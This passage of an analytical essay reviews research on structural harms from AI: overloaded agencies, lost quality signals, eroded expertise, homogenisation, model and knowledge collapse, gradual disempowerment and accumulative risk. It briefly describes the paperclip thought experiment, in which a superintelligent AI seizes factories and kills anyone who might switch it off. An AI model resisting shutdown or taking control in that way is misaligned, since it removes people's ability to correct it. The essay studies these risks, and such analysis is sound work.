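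The classification depends on a narrow idea of alignment. A developer that wanted its model to preserve variety in public debate would consider a model that reduced that variety badly aligned. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues move toward this wider idea themselves when they recommend training models to express uncertainty and to prioritize productive disagreement over pleasing the user.

### Overload

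Writing to an agency used to take enough time and effort to limit the number of letters to what officials could read. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this time and effort "friction" and argue that AI removes it for writers without increasing officials' limited attention.

Suppose an agency's staff can read 400 comments a day, and 900 arrive every day for 60 days. The staff read 24,000 of the 54,000 comments, and the remaining 30,000 would take them another 75 days. If no more than 400 had arrived each day, they would have read them all. The damage therefore begins abruptly once arrivals exceed 400 a day, and an agency that has coped with rising numbers for years may have little warning.

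The agency might try to filter out comments that people drafted with AI. Suppose people wrote 18,000 of the comments unaided and used chatbots for the other 36,000. A filter that catches every AI-drafted comment but wrongly rejects 5% of the unaided ones will discard 900 of them. The agency could read the remaining 17,100, but it would have ignored 36,000 people who sincerely held the views they sent and broke no rule. A more lenient filter that still wrongly rejected 5% of the unaided comments would have to remove about 81% of the AI-drafted ones to bring the total down to 24,000. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that detectors become less reliable when someone paraphrases or lightly edits the text.

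Campaigners also have a reason to make the problem worse. If each group expects the others to send thousands of letters, it will send thousands too, so that officials notice its cause. Game theorists call this a congestion game, in which everyone's sensible choice slows a resource they all share, as when too many drivers take the same road. Officials may respond with complicated forms or paid priority channels, which reduce the number of letters but favor people with time, money and staff.

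People can overload public institutions without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. That campaign needed many coordinated people, but one person with a language model can now write a large number of different requests.

The calculation assumes that officials must read each submission separately and that their capacity is fixed. Neither assumption has to hold for a public consultation. Software can group comments that make the same point, and the IRS said it had enough staff for the large number of comments it received. The assumptions fit a benefits tribunal much better. It can't decide one claimant's appeal by reading another's, so twice as many appeals mean roughly twice as much work, even if every appeal is honest and well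 written.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest changing how people take part. On some platforms, participants vote on short statements instead of sending letters, and the software highlights statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. Another option is a randomly chosen panel of citizens, since sending more letters can't add members to it. Both require a way to confirm that participants are real people.

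The epistemic flood is the same problem outside government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that anyone correcting a widespread claim has to find its many variants, trace their origins, write a reply, and get it noticed in the same crowded channels. When nobody can check most of what appears online, platforms rank it by signals such as clicks and watch time, which don't measure accuracy. This theory assumes checking will remain slower than writing. AI can speed up some checks, such as comparing a quotation with its source, but finding out what happened at a meeting may still require calling the people who were there.

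### Lost signals

Even an agency that could read every letter would have a problem if its officials treated polished writing as a sign of careful thought. Suppose it receives 1,000 letters about a rule, half from people who thought carefully about it and half from people who didn't. Before chatbots, 60% of the careful letters and 10% of the careless ones are polished. Of the 350 polished letters, 300 are careful, so a polished letter has about an 86% chance of being careful.

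Now suppose that AI raises the share of letters that are polished to 95% for serious letters and 90% for careless ones. Then 475 serious letters and 450 careless ones are polished, and the chance that a polished letter is serious falls to 51%. An official who picked any letter at random would have a 50% chance of finding a serious one, so polish now barely helps the official identify serious letters.

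Polish helps readers identify serious letters only to the extent that serious letters are polished more often than careless ones. Before chatbots they were polished six times as often, and afterward barely more often. This ruins the signal even if careless letters never become better than serious ones and no letter contains a lie.

In the same example, chatbots help people who think carefully but write badly, even though the official loses a way to find careful thinkers. Before chatbots, 200 of the 500 serious letters were unpolished, and an official who trusted polish might have ignored them. Afterward, only 25 serious letters are unpolished.

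The example may understate the problem because it assumes the two groups are equal in size, and easier writing may attract more careless letters. With three careless letters for every serious one, a polished letter would have only a 26% chance of being serious.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) makes a similar argument about deception. Many institutions developed their procedures when certain kinds of proof, such as a familiar voice or a convincing document, were hard to fake and therefore informative. The paper's examples are mostly frauds, including a video meeting in which criminals impersonated an employee's colleagues, but such proof can lose its value just as easily when honest people can produce it with little effort.

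Ferrara also predicts that people may come to distrust all digital evidence, including genuine evidence. This distrust would harm everyone, even though it would be reasonable for each person. An engineer with an important warning could no longer stand out by writing a clear letter, so they would need some other proof of expertise, such as a professional license or an appearance at a hearing.

The theory assumes that officials rely on polish and have nothing better to use. This is probably only partly true of public comments, because Marcum and Paine describe agencies looking for distinct arguments. If a letter reports that a heater model failed in 12 of 40 old buildings, officials can ask for the test records, however the sender drafted it. A letter that only expresses deep concern gives them nothing to check, and its wording used to be one of the few clues to how much the sender cared.

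### Erosion of expertise and accountability

Overload and lost signals can affect even institutions that don't use AI. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) focus more on institutions that adopt it. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law, medicine or journalism, and "organization" to mean the courts, hospitals and newspapers that put those norms into practice. They argue that AI's design weakens institutions, whether or not anyone wants that result.

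Hartzog and Silbey use the idea of an affordance, a feature of an object that suggests how to use it. A coffee mug's handle, for example, suggests picking the mug up. They think that AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, automate choices and avoid dealing with one another, and that each of these habits removes something an institution needs.

The first thing an institution loses is expertise. Employees get less practice and have less to teach their successors when AI does a task well, and they have to spend time finding and repairing its mistakes when it does the task badly. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the institution loses either way. For example, a junior official who spends two years summarizing public comments learns which objections tend to matter. If AI writes excellent summaries instead, the agency saves her time now, but in 20 years it may have no senior official who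 can tell when a summary has missed something.

Automatedches also make rules harder to see and dispute. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000 in back taxes. When she contests it, officials tell her that a new AI system found the debt but they don't know exactly how. The bill may be correct, but neither she nor the officials can tell whether the reasoning was fair. Automation also removes people who might refuse to go along with a bad decision. Hartzog and Silbey's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who didn't report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a system error.

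Hartzog and Silbey argue that people who deal mostly with agreeable software get less practice at handling disagreement. Institutions need their members to argue with one another and still accept shared roles and rules.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain more precisely why accountability might fail. A court can cross-examine an official about her reasons, but nobody can yet reliably confirm that the reasoning a model displays actually produced its answer. Auditors can examine hundreds of decisions, but not millions. The developer may also keep the model's workings secret under commercial law. The researchers accept that human officials can be opaque too, and think that institutions could cope with any one of these problems alone.

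They also worry about who sets the rules for models. Developers write documents that describe how their models should behave, including which requests to refuse, and a government that buys a model may adopt those choices without debating them. This concern assumes that the government can't or won't change the model's settings. Governments can also adapt models that developers have released for anyone to run, but someone still has to decide whose values to include.

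The theory that AI could concentrate power requires a much bigger assumption. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable because they don't depend on citizens' taxes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear a similar effect if AI replaces so many workers, officials and soldiers that governments no longer need public cooperation. That would take far more automation than a chatbot that drafts letters provides.

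Hartzog and Silbey say that these harms follow when people use AI as designed. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarizes their view as being that in most cases AI is "working exactly as intended". Some of their examples don't fit this claim. They mention an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration that reportedly invented studies, which is an error. They also say that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used AI to watch federal employees, which many people would call misuse. Other examples concern predictive systems used in bail and sentencing. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the paper but wants the word "generative" in its title, because its criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI.

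An affordance also makes a use easy but not unavoidable, so Hartzog and Silbey rely on a further claim that people under pressure to save time and money will take the shortcuts AI offers. That is plausible, but it is a prediction, and one of their footnotes contains a counterexample. When legal database companies offered law schools cheap access on condition that they train students on those products, some schools built free public databases instead.

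Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues in a reply to Hartzog and Silbey that they compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be (abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). Real courts are slow and expensive, and many people can't afford a lawyer. For them, the alternative to imperfect help from a chatbot may be no help at all. Perlman wants to know which uses of AI would make existing institutions worse and which would make them better.

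Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, agrees that institutions were already in trouble but finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. He thinks the strength of Hartzog and Silbey's paper is that it treats institutions as social processes, which can decay even while they produce more legal advice or more news. But he doubts that AI started the decay, and calls it "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". In 2020, for example, *New York Times* reporters publicly criticized the editor of the paper's separate opinion section, who later lost his job. Horwitz sees this as evidence that people had stopped respecting institutional roles before chatbots arrived.

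Institutions may also adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may have only years to make changes that used to take decades, and that AI may damage the organizations that would have to adapt. Nobody has shown that adaptation will be too slow, but researchers can test their argument by measuring whether institutions are changing their procedures faster than they are losing skills.

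These objections weaken the conclusion that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions, but they do not refute the mechanism. An agency that automates the work through which its staff learn will probably lose expertise unless it trains them another way, such as by having new officials summarize some comments themselves. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, a podcast interview (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), includes a discussion of the case for tools built for a single institution. If such tools would do less damage, the harm comes from particular designs and uses of AI, and some of it is avoidable.

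### Loss of variety

When many people use the same model, the group's judgment can also get worse even as each person's judgment improves. The February draft by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues refers to Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is more accurate than a single voter.

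Suppose nine officials vote on whether a proposed rule will work, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine instead adopt the same chatbot's answer, which is right 80% of the time, each official becomes more accurate, but the committee's accuracy falls to 80% because they all make the same mistakes.

This result depends on the numbers. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would improve the committee, so better models weaken the argument for questions that have a correct answer. The February draft also acknowledges that the officials' mistakes were probably never independent, since the officials read the same newspapers and reports. The argument is harder to rebut when a question has no single correct answer, such as whether a housing shortage is mainly a problem of planning, wages or migration.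 More accurate models don't help if they lead everyone to overlook the same approach.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI's influence is harder to correct than a newspaper's. When a newspaper publishes a misleading article, its rivals can read it and object, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. They accept that companies have a commercial reason to make models more varied, especially for scientific research, where a model that always suggests the same hypothesis is of little use. They expect less pressure for variety in government communications, legal work and everyday questions, where people often prefer a safe and predictable answer.

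*Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) examines whose ideas become the default. Models learn mostly from text on the internet, where some languages and cultures dominate. A minority community's school can choose its library books but can't afford to train a large model, so using AI to write its lessons may bring in another culture's assumptions. Abiri and Towfigh say that current alignment methods change a model's outputs without changing what it has learned, and they want the law to regulate training. Their argument may underestimate how far a community could adapt an existing model, though adapting one would still take work and money.

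Models could also polarize people. An assistant that has long-term memory and tends to please its users may keep giving them reasons for what they already believe. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, this becomes a problem for society only if such assistants replace sources that used to challenge people, if long-term memory becomes common, and if companies earn more by keeping users comfortable than by correcting them. This reinforcement can occur alongside homogenization. For example, two people may grow more confident in opposite views while defending them with the same few arguments.

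### Model collapse

Models may also lose rare content and variety over repeated rounds of training on one another's output, which is called model collapse. A simple statistical exercise shows why this can happen without any faulty data.

Start with a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which has an average and a variance, a measure of how widely its values spread. Draw *n* values from it at random, then fit a new bell curve by calculating their average and their mean squared distance from that average. Draw *n* values from the new curve, fit another, and continue. The average of a sample lies closer to the sampled values than the true average does, so each fit tends to underestimate the spread. In expectation, each round multiplies the variance by

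1 − 1/*n*.

With 100 values in each round, the expected variance falls by 1% per round. About 37% remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500. Rare values disappear first, because a sample of 100 may not contain something that occurs once in a thousand draws, and the curve fitted to that sample then makes it rarer still. A standard correction, dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, keeps the expected variance constant. But random errors still accumulate, and almost every long chain of fits eventually shrinks toward a single value.

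The exercise assumes that every round discards the original data, and keeping some of it changes the result. If 10 of the 100 values in each round are fresh draws from the original curve, they keep pulling the new curve back toward it, and the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting level instead of falling toward zero. This is the main reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable, since developers can keep text from before chatbots and collect new text from people. Some of the problem remains, because developers need to know which text people wrote, and there may be very little of it on rare topics.

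Language models are much more complicated than bell curves, but similar errors affect them. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with the first formal account of model collapse, which they demonstrated in OPT-125m, a small language model. It lists three sources of error: the training sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent everything in the data, and training may not find the best version of the model. Some studies found that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse. The field still has no general definition of collapse, so researchers can disagree about whether it has occurred if they measure different things, such as accuracy or variety.

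Models have become far more capable since 2023 even as AI-written text has spread online, which is evidence against the prediction of a general decline in quality. It is weaker evidence against a loss of variety, because a model can become better at mathematics and still mention fewer minority opinions or obscure books.

By 2026 researchers were also studying forms of collapse that don't require retraining. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) finds in simulations that a model's answers lose variety when the pages it retrieves contain its own earlier answers. It also suggests that people could create the same feedback loop by publishing chatbot answers in their own words. For example, a journalist might ask a chatbot for the best films of all time and write an article about its list. Another chatbot might then find the article and treat it as independent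 support for the list. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote every sentence.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects model collapse to Rogers' paradox, an older puzzle about learning. Copying someone else's knowledge takes less effort than discovering it, so copying spreads. But as fewer people check the world for themselves, the copied knowledge becomes outdated, until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves. The population as a whole may then gain nothing from copying. Language models add a second layer of copying, because people copy from models and models copy from text that other models generated. The paper also describes a 2026 simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people escaped the paradox by relearning something for themselves whenever the AI's answer failed. That remedy works only if people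 notice the failure and still know how to learn without help.

### Knowledge collapse

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to humans. Unlike model collapse, which happens to software, it would happen to people. Books and experts needn't disappear for this to happen. If asking a chatbot is much easier than visiting a library, and the chatbot usually gives mainstream answers, less common knowledge may survive on the shelves while hardly anyone encounters it. *Narrowing the Horizon* points out that similar outputs aren't a problem in themselves, but become one when a few models are the main way people find things out.

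This version of the theory assumes that people will settle for the easier source even when it leaves things out. Someone choosing a film is more likely to do that than a historian whose career depends on finding a neglected document.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine a different cause, which is that good advice may remove people's reason to learn. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Their mathematical model relies on three main assumptions:

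- Knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge.
- The effort of solving one's own problem also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge, but nobody receives a personal reward for that contribution.
- AI gives advice about particular cases and, in the basic version, adds nothing to general knowledge.

For example, a heating engineer who works out why a new heater fails in an old building solves her customer's problem and learns something other engineers could use. She might report it in a public consultation. If AI tells her how to fix the heater, she has less reason to investigate. Her customer is just as happy, but other engineers may never learn the general lesson. If enough engineers do the same, general knowledge falls behind as heaters and buildings change, and eventually the AI's advice becomes less useful too.

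*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives a simplified version of this process. Each period, the stock of general knowledge loses a fraction δ and gains λ*e*, where *e* is people's effort and λ is how much each unit of effort contributes. The stock stops changing when gains equal losses, at λ*e*/δ. Suppose 5% of knowledge goes out of date each year and people add 4 units, which sustains a stock of 80. If AI halves their effort, the stock will eventually fall to 40, but after ten years it will still be about 64. People could therefore enjoy better advice for a long time before noticing the loss.

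Acemoglu and colleagues show that the stock of knowledge can fall to zero, not just shrink, if people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards. In their model, the disutility of effort *e* is *e*^α/α, where α is greater than 1. When α is close to 1, each extra unit of effort is only slightly more tiring than the last, so people change how hard they work a great deal when the reward changes.

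When general knowledge *X* is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α is 1.2, that exponent is 2.5. When knowledge halves, the effort needed falls to 25% of its previous level, but the effort people make falls to about 18%, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If α is 1.5, the exponent is 1, so people's effort falls only to 50% and knowledge recovers.

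Collapse can become a stable outcome only if α is below 1.25, which means that a 1% fall in the reward for effort would reduce effort by more than 4%. Someone who looks up programming answers only when she has to might respond this strongly, but a doctor who must pass examinations and follow professional rules seems less likely to.

When effort is this responsive, a society can settle at a high level of general knowledge or slide to zero, depending on where it starts. More accurate AI advice widens the range of starting points that lead to collapse, and above some level of accuracy every starting point does. Welfare can therefore rise with accuracy at first and then fall. According to the MIT Stone Center, this implies a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such advice, to let general knowledge recover, and then a permanent cap on its accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better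 ways of pooling what people learn always help, which offers a less drastic remedy.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that combine people's knowledge and then influence what those people believe. They find that if a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad class of situations. Local or specialized systems improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

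The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is the least realistic, since AI already helps scientists design new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this example and relax the assumption in an extension where AI generates its own data. Knowledge then falls to a positive level instead of zero, as long as AI's data can't fully replace human effort. If it can fully replace that effort, the argument for collapse fails, although people might still object to depending on knowledge that only machines maintain.

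Kallel and El Louadi mainly object that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI accuracy, even though the result depends on it. They also note that people may spend the time they save on harder problems, which could produce more general knowledge than the work they gave up. A fall in public discussion wouldn't be conclusive evidence, because people might be having the same discussions in private chats and company documents. They consider a cap on accuracy politically unrealistic, and it's hard to imagine a government telling doctors to use a less accurate diagnostic tool for the sake of future medicine.

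In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats everyone as the same kind of learner. Real societies include older experts who teach, edit and correct others because they care about the next generation or about their reputation. AI advice doesn't remove those motives. If even a few such people keep contributing, general knowledge can't fall to zero, for the same reason that it can't when AI generates useful data of its own.

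Robbins is right about the mathematics, but a society could lose most of its knowledge without that knowledge falling to zero. Today's older experts learned as beginners by solving ordinary problems. If AI solves those problems instead, there may be fewer experts in 30 years, unless employers and universities pay people to learn things a machine could already tell them.

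## Whether ordinary harms can lead to catastrophe

A society that slowly lost its experts would be worse off, but the catastrophic definition excludes that loss from AI safety unless it leads to catastrophe. Several researchers argue that harms of this kind could do so. Small harms might build up until society collapses. Institutions might stop serving people whose work they no longer need. Damaged institutions might also fail to stop another danger, such as an engineered disease. If any of these arguments is right, some work on overwhelmed agencies and weakened journals counts as AI safety even under the catastrophic definition.

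### Harms that build up

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Most writers imagine AI causing one suddenly. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's factories and energy supply and kills anyone who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

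Her illustration is set in 2040, after years in which several problems have grown side by side:

- Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals hijack household devices to attack power and communication networks, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves and trust one another less.
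- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on how to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

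Most of this is misuse rather than harm without technical failure, including the propaganda, the hacking, the pathogens and the attack that sets off the collapse. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications. An overwhelmed agency could still contribute to a catastrophe by making the damage harder to repair, for example if officials overlooked an engineer's warning about the power grid.

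Harms accumulate only when they arrive faster than people can fix them. Suppose a society's institutions suffer 4 units of damage a year, and people repair 20% of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 20 units, when repairs equal new damage. If the repair rate drops to 5%, the damage climbs toward 80 units and passes 60 after about 22 years. A blackout that the society would have survived at 20 units might destroy it at 60, even though the yearly harm never increased. Kasirzadeh similarly assumes that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as the damage spreads.

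A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and permanence is the hardest part of the argument to support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread worldwide, but not that it would last. Connections also help with recovery, because a country with working factories can send transformers and medicine to a country without them.

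Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total is dangerous. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but nobody has a similar measure for adding up harms as different as a misread consultation and a hijacked refrigerator. She leaves it to other work to determine where the critical thresholds lie, and she responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by calling for better monitoring and simulations. Until someone builds these, the theory can explain how ordinary harms might lead to collapse, but funders can't use it to identify which harms are likely to do so.

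### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and labor has received about 60% of it for over a century. Companies therefore have to sell things that people want, to customers who mostly earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do before it dies out.

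AI could end this dependence even if no system tries to seize power. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to a few steps, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs as a result, and they can no longer afford to survive.

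Only some of the steps are possible with today's AI.

| Step | What AI would have to do | Possible with today's AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and companies rely on AI advice | Give useful advice and write usable drafts | Yes |
| Employers stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take | Seem likely to do those jobs soon | Yes |
| Most income no longer comes from work | Do most jobs, including physical ones, more cheaply than people | No |
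| Governments can manage without most taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Run most of the economy, administration and security forces | No |
| People can't regain their influence | Help those in power predict and suppress resistance indefinitely | No |

The flooded agency fits this account only loosely, because its officials want to know what the public thinks but can't find out. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world where officials might find out easily but have little reason to care. Today's structural harms could weaken people's influence early on, but they wouldn't remove a government's need for its citizens.

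Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may fail to correct one another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But in their view, people would then depend on the state when the state no longer depended on their taxes, and rich companies could use their money to shape laws and public opinion. The argument relies heavily on economic change making governments less accountable. If governments remained accountable, voters could still undo the damage.

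In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them and resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Countries also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over technology, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

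This is the best objection to the scenario, but the historical examples support it only partly. The looms stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The printing press is a better precedent for generative AI because it changed how information spread. Societies adapted to it, but Jedlička thinks it plausibly contributed to a long series of European conflicts, including the Thirty Years' War. This suggests that people can recover from an information shock, though perhaps only after terrible harm. Kulveit and colleagues could also answer that presses never replaced readers, workers or soldiers, and that a strike gives workers little leverage when AI can do their jobs. Earlier recoveries are therefore better evidence that societies can adapt to today's chatbots than that they can adapt to AI that could replace almost everyone.

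Others question whether institutions could ever do without people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) argues that even AGI doesn't promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". The Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) likewise rejects treating AI as a separate species and compares it to electricity and the internet.

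*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect pressure toward a loss of influence. Their case for permanence is weaker because it depends on technology that doesn't yet exist and on people failing to act while they still can. They believe people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

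### Damaged protection against other dangers

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that society needs working institutions to decide what counts as safe AI and to hold developers to that standard. If AI damages these institutions, through overload or the loss of useful signals, people become less able to deal with more dangerous AI later. This argument requires neither a collapse nor mass automation. They think current systems are already doing this damage.

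Suppose an agency proposes tests for whether AI models can help someone design a virus. A biologist writes that the tests miss an important technique, but officials overlook her comment among 40,000 others. A year later, a model passes the tests and helps a terrorist start an epidemic. The other comments didn't cause the epidemic, but they made officials miss a warning that could have helped prevent it.

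A modest loss of protection can double the number of dangerous models that reach the public. If regulators catch 90 of every 100 dangerous models, 10 get through. If they catch only 80, 20 get through, even though regulators have become only about 11% less effective.

The damage to the institution also doesn't have to be permanent. The agency might improve its procedures within two years, but an epidemic that began before then could still kill millions of people. This argument is therefore easier to defend than the other two, which both depend on the loss being irreversible. It still depends on institutions adapting too slowly and on other safeguards, such as the developer's own tests, missing the same danger.

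Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give a reason to expect slow adaptation. In the past, when the rich captured a government, popular movements and the threat of unrest could restore some balance, and even a state that became more oppressive still needed its people's labor. AI could weaken several of these pressures at once. But that prediction is about widespread automation, and it is little help in judging whether an agency can redesign a comment form in time. The IRS, for example, coped with the large number of comments it received.

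A more serious problem is that almost any harm can be linked to a catastrophe in this way. A navigation app that causes traffic jams might delay an inspector on the day of a chemical leak. If such a link were enough, the catastrophic definition would cover nearly every harm from AI and hardly differ from the broad definition.

Supporters of the argument can avoid this by saying which institution protects against which danger, and roughly how much of that protection AI removes. Peer review in virology, public health warnings and rules on AI testing are good candidates. Supporters also have to separate the damage AI does from other causes of regulatory failure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, lists governance failure as a risk in its own right and defines it as oversight that fails to keep pace with AI. A regulator can fall behind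 because the technology moves quickly, even if it has never received an AI-written letter.

### A catastrophe caused by mediocre AI

One speculative story about the near future combines parts of these arguments but assumes that AI never becomes very capable. A company fires 99% of its architects and has customers design buildings with a chatbot. The buildings are moldy, too hot in summer and inaccessible to wheelchairs, but they are cheap, and investors cover the company's losses. The same happens in other professions. When experts object, AI companies use their control of the media to dismiss them as selfish. Scientific journals accept worthless AI-written papers, governments cut university funding, and soon few people can still spot the mistakes. Finally, a chief executive trusts a chatbot's assurance that it is safe to connect an AI warning system to the nuclear arsenal. The system mistakes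 balloons for missiles and starts a war.

The writer considers this very unlikely, but thinks it is in some ways more plausible than the usual stories about superintelligence. It shows that the danger of an AI system depends on how much authority people give it as well as how capable it is. In the story, nobody is left in a position to distrust the computer, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did.

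The story has two weaknesses as an argument about structural harm. Most of its disasters begin with errors, such as a building without a boiler room, so it isn't mainly about AI that works as intended. The errors are also easy to see, yet the public never manages to force a change, even after planes crash and the lights go out. A single rule that only people may launch nuclear weapons would have prevented the ending. Today's strongest models are also much more capable than those in the story, so it is less plausible as a forecast, though people can trust a capable system too much as well.

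### Resilience and the boundary dispute

People who disagree about these scenarios might still agree to make society better at withstanding and repairing damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this resilience "the most neglected component" of the defenses against AI risk and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or restricting access to them. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform.

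Kapoor and colleagues criticize two common attitudes: expecting superintelligence to sweep aside every obstacle to change, and treating existing organizations as fixed and trying to make the technology fit them. If told that AI can't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years, they would ask how to make drug testing faster. The same approach to public comments would favor redesigning the consultation over trying to ban chatbots.

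They also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. That may give hospitals and companies time to prepare, but it doesn't help the agency flooded with letters much. Letter writers can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while the agency may need years to change its procedures, so in this case slow change delays the benefits of AI more than the harm.

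Others have reached similar conclusions about the neglect of resilience. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* says that people discuss in detail how to build and align advanced AI but say little about preparing society for it. Most experts in a 2026 survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, wanted a coordinated effort on resilience and urged that institutions come first. These are informed opinions, but showing that resilience is the most neglected defense would require comparing what governments, companies and charities spend on each defense and what that spending achieves.

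A focus on resilience makes the dispute over what counts as AI safety less important for some projects. For example, a better way to find new evidence among 40,000 public comments would help an agency write rules on both library hours and dangerous viruses. Supporters of the broad definition and of the catastrophic one could both fund it, for different reasons.

They would still disagree about what to do first. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe might prioritize backup power for hospitals and faster vaccine production, and fund work on public comments only at agencies that oversee dangerous technology. Someone with a broader view might start with courts and local newspapers. The label also still matters where a grant program or government institute can spend money only on "AI safety".

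Resilience offers less protection against gradual disempowerment, because there might be no obvious breakdown to repair. Engineers can tell when a power grid has failed and work to restore it, but a country whose government no longer needed its citizens might still have low crime, efficient services and a growing economy.

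## Experiments on writing, belief and skill

Much of the worry about lost variety and lost expertise starts with claims about individuals, for example, that people who use the same chatbot write alike, or that people who delegate a task forget how to do it. Researchers can test these claims by deciding at random who gets to use AI. If the groups are large enough, they will otherwise be alike on average, so a clear difference in their results is an effect of the AI.

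### Better stories with less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Access to up to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%, where usefulness meant roughly that the story suited its audience and could become a book. The writers who did worst on a test of creativity gained the most, and those who did best gained almost nothing.

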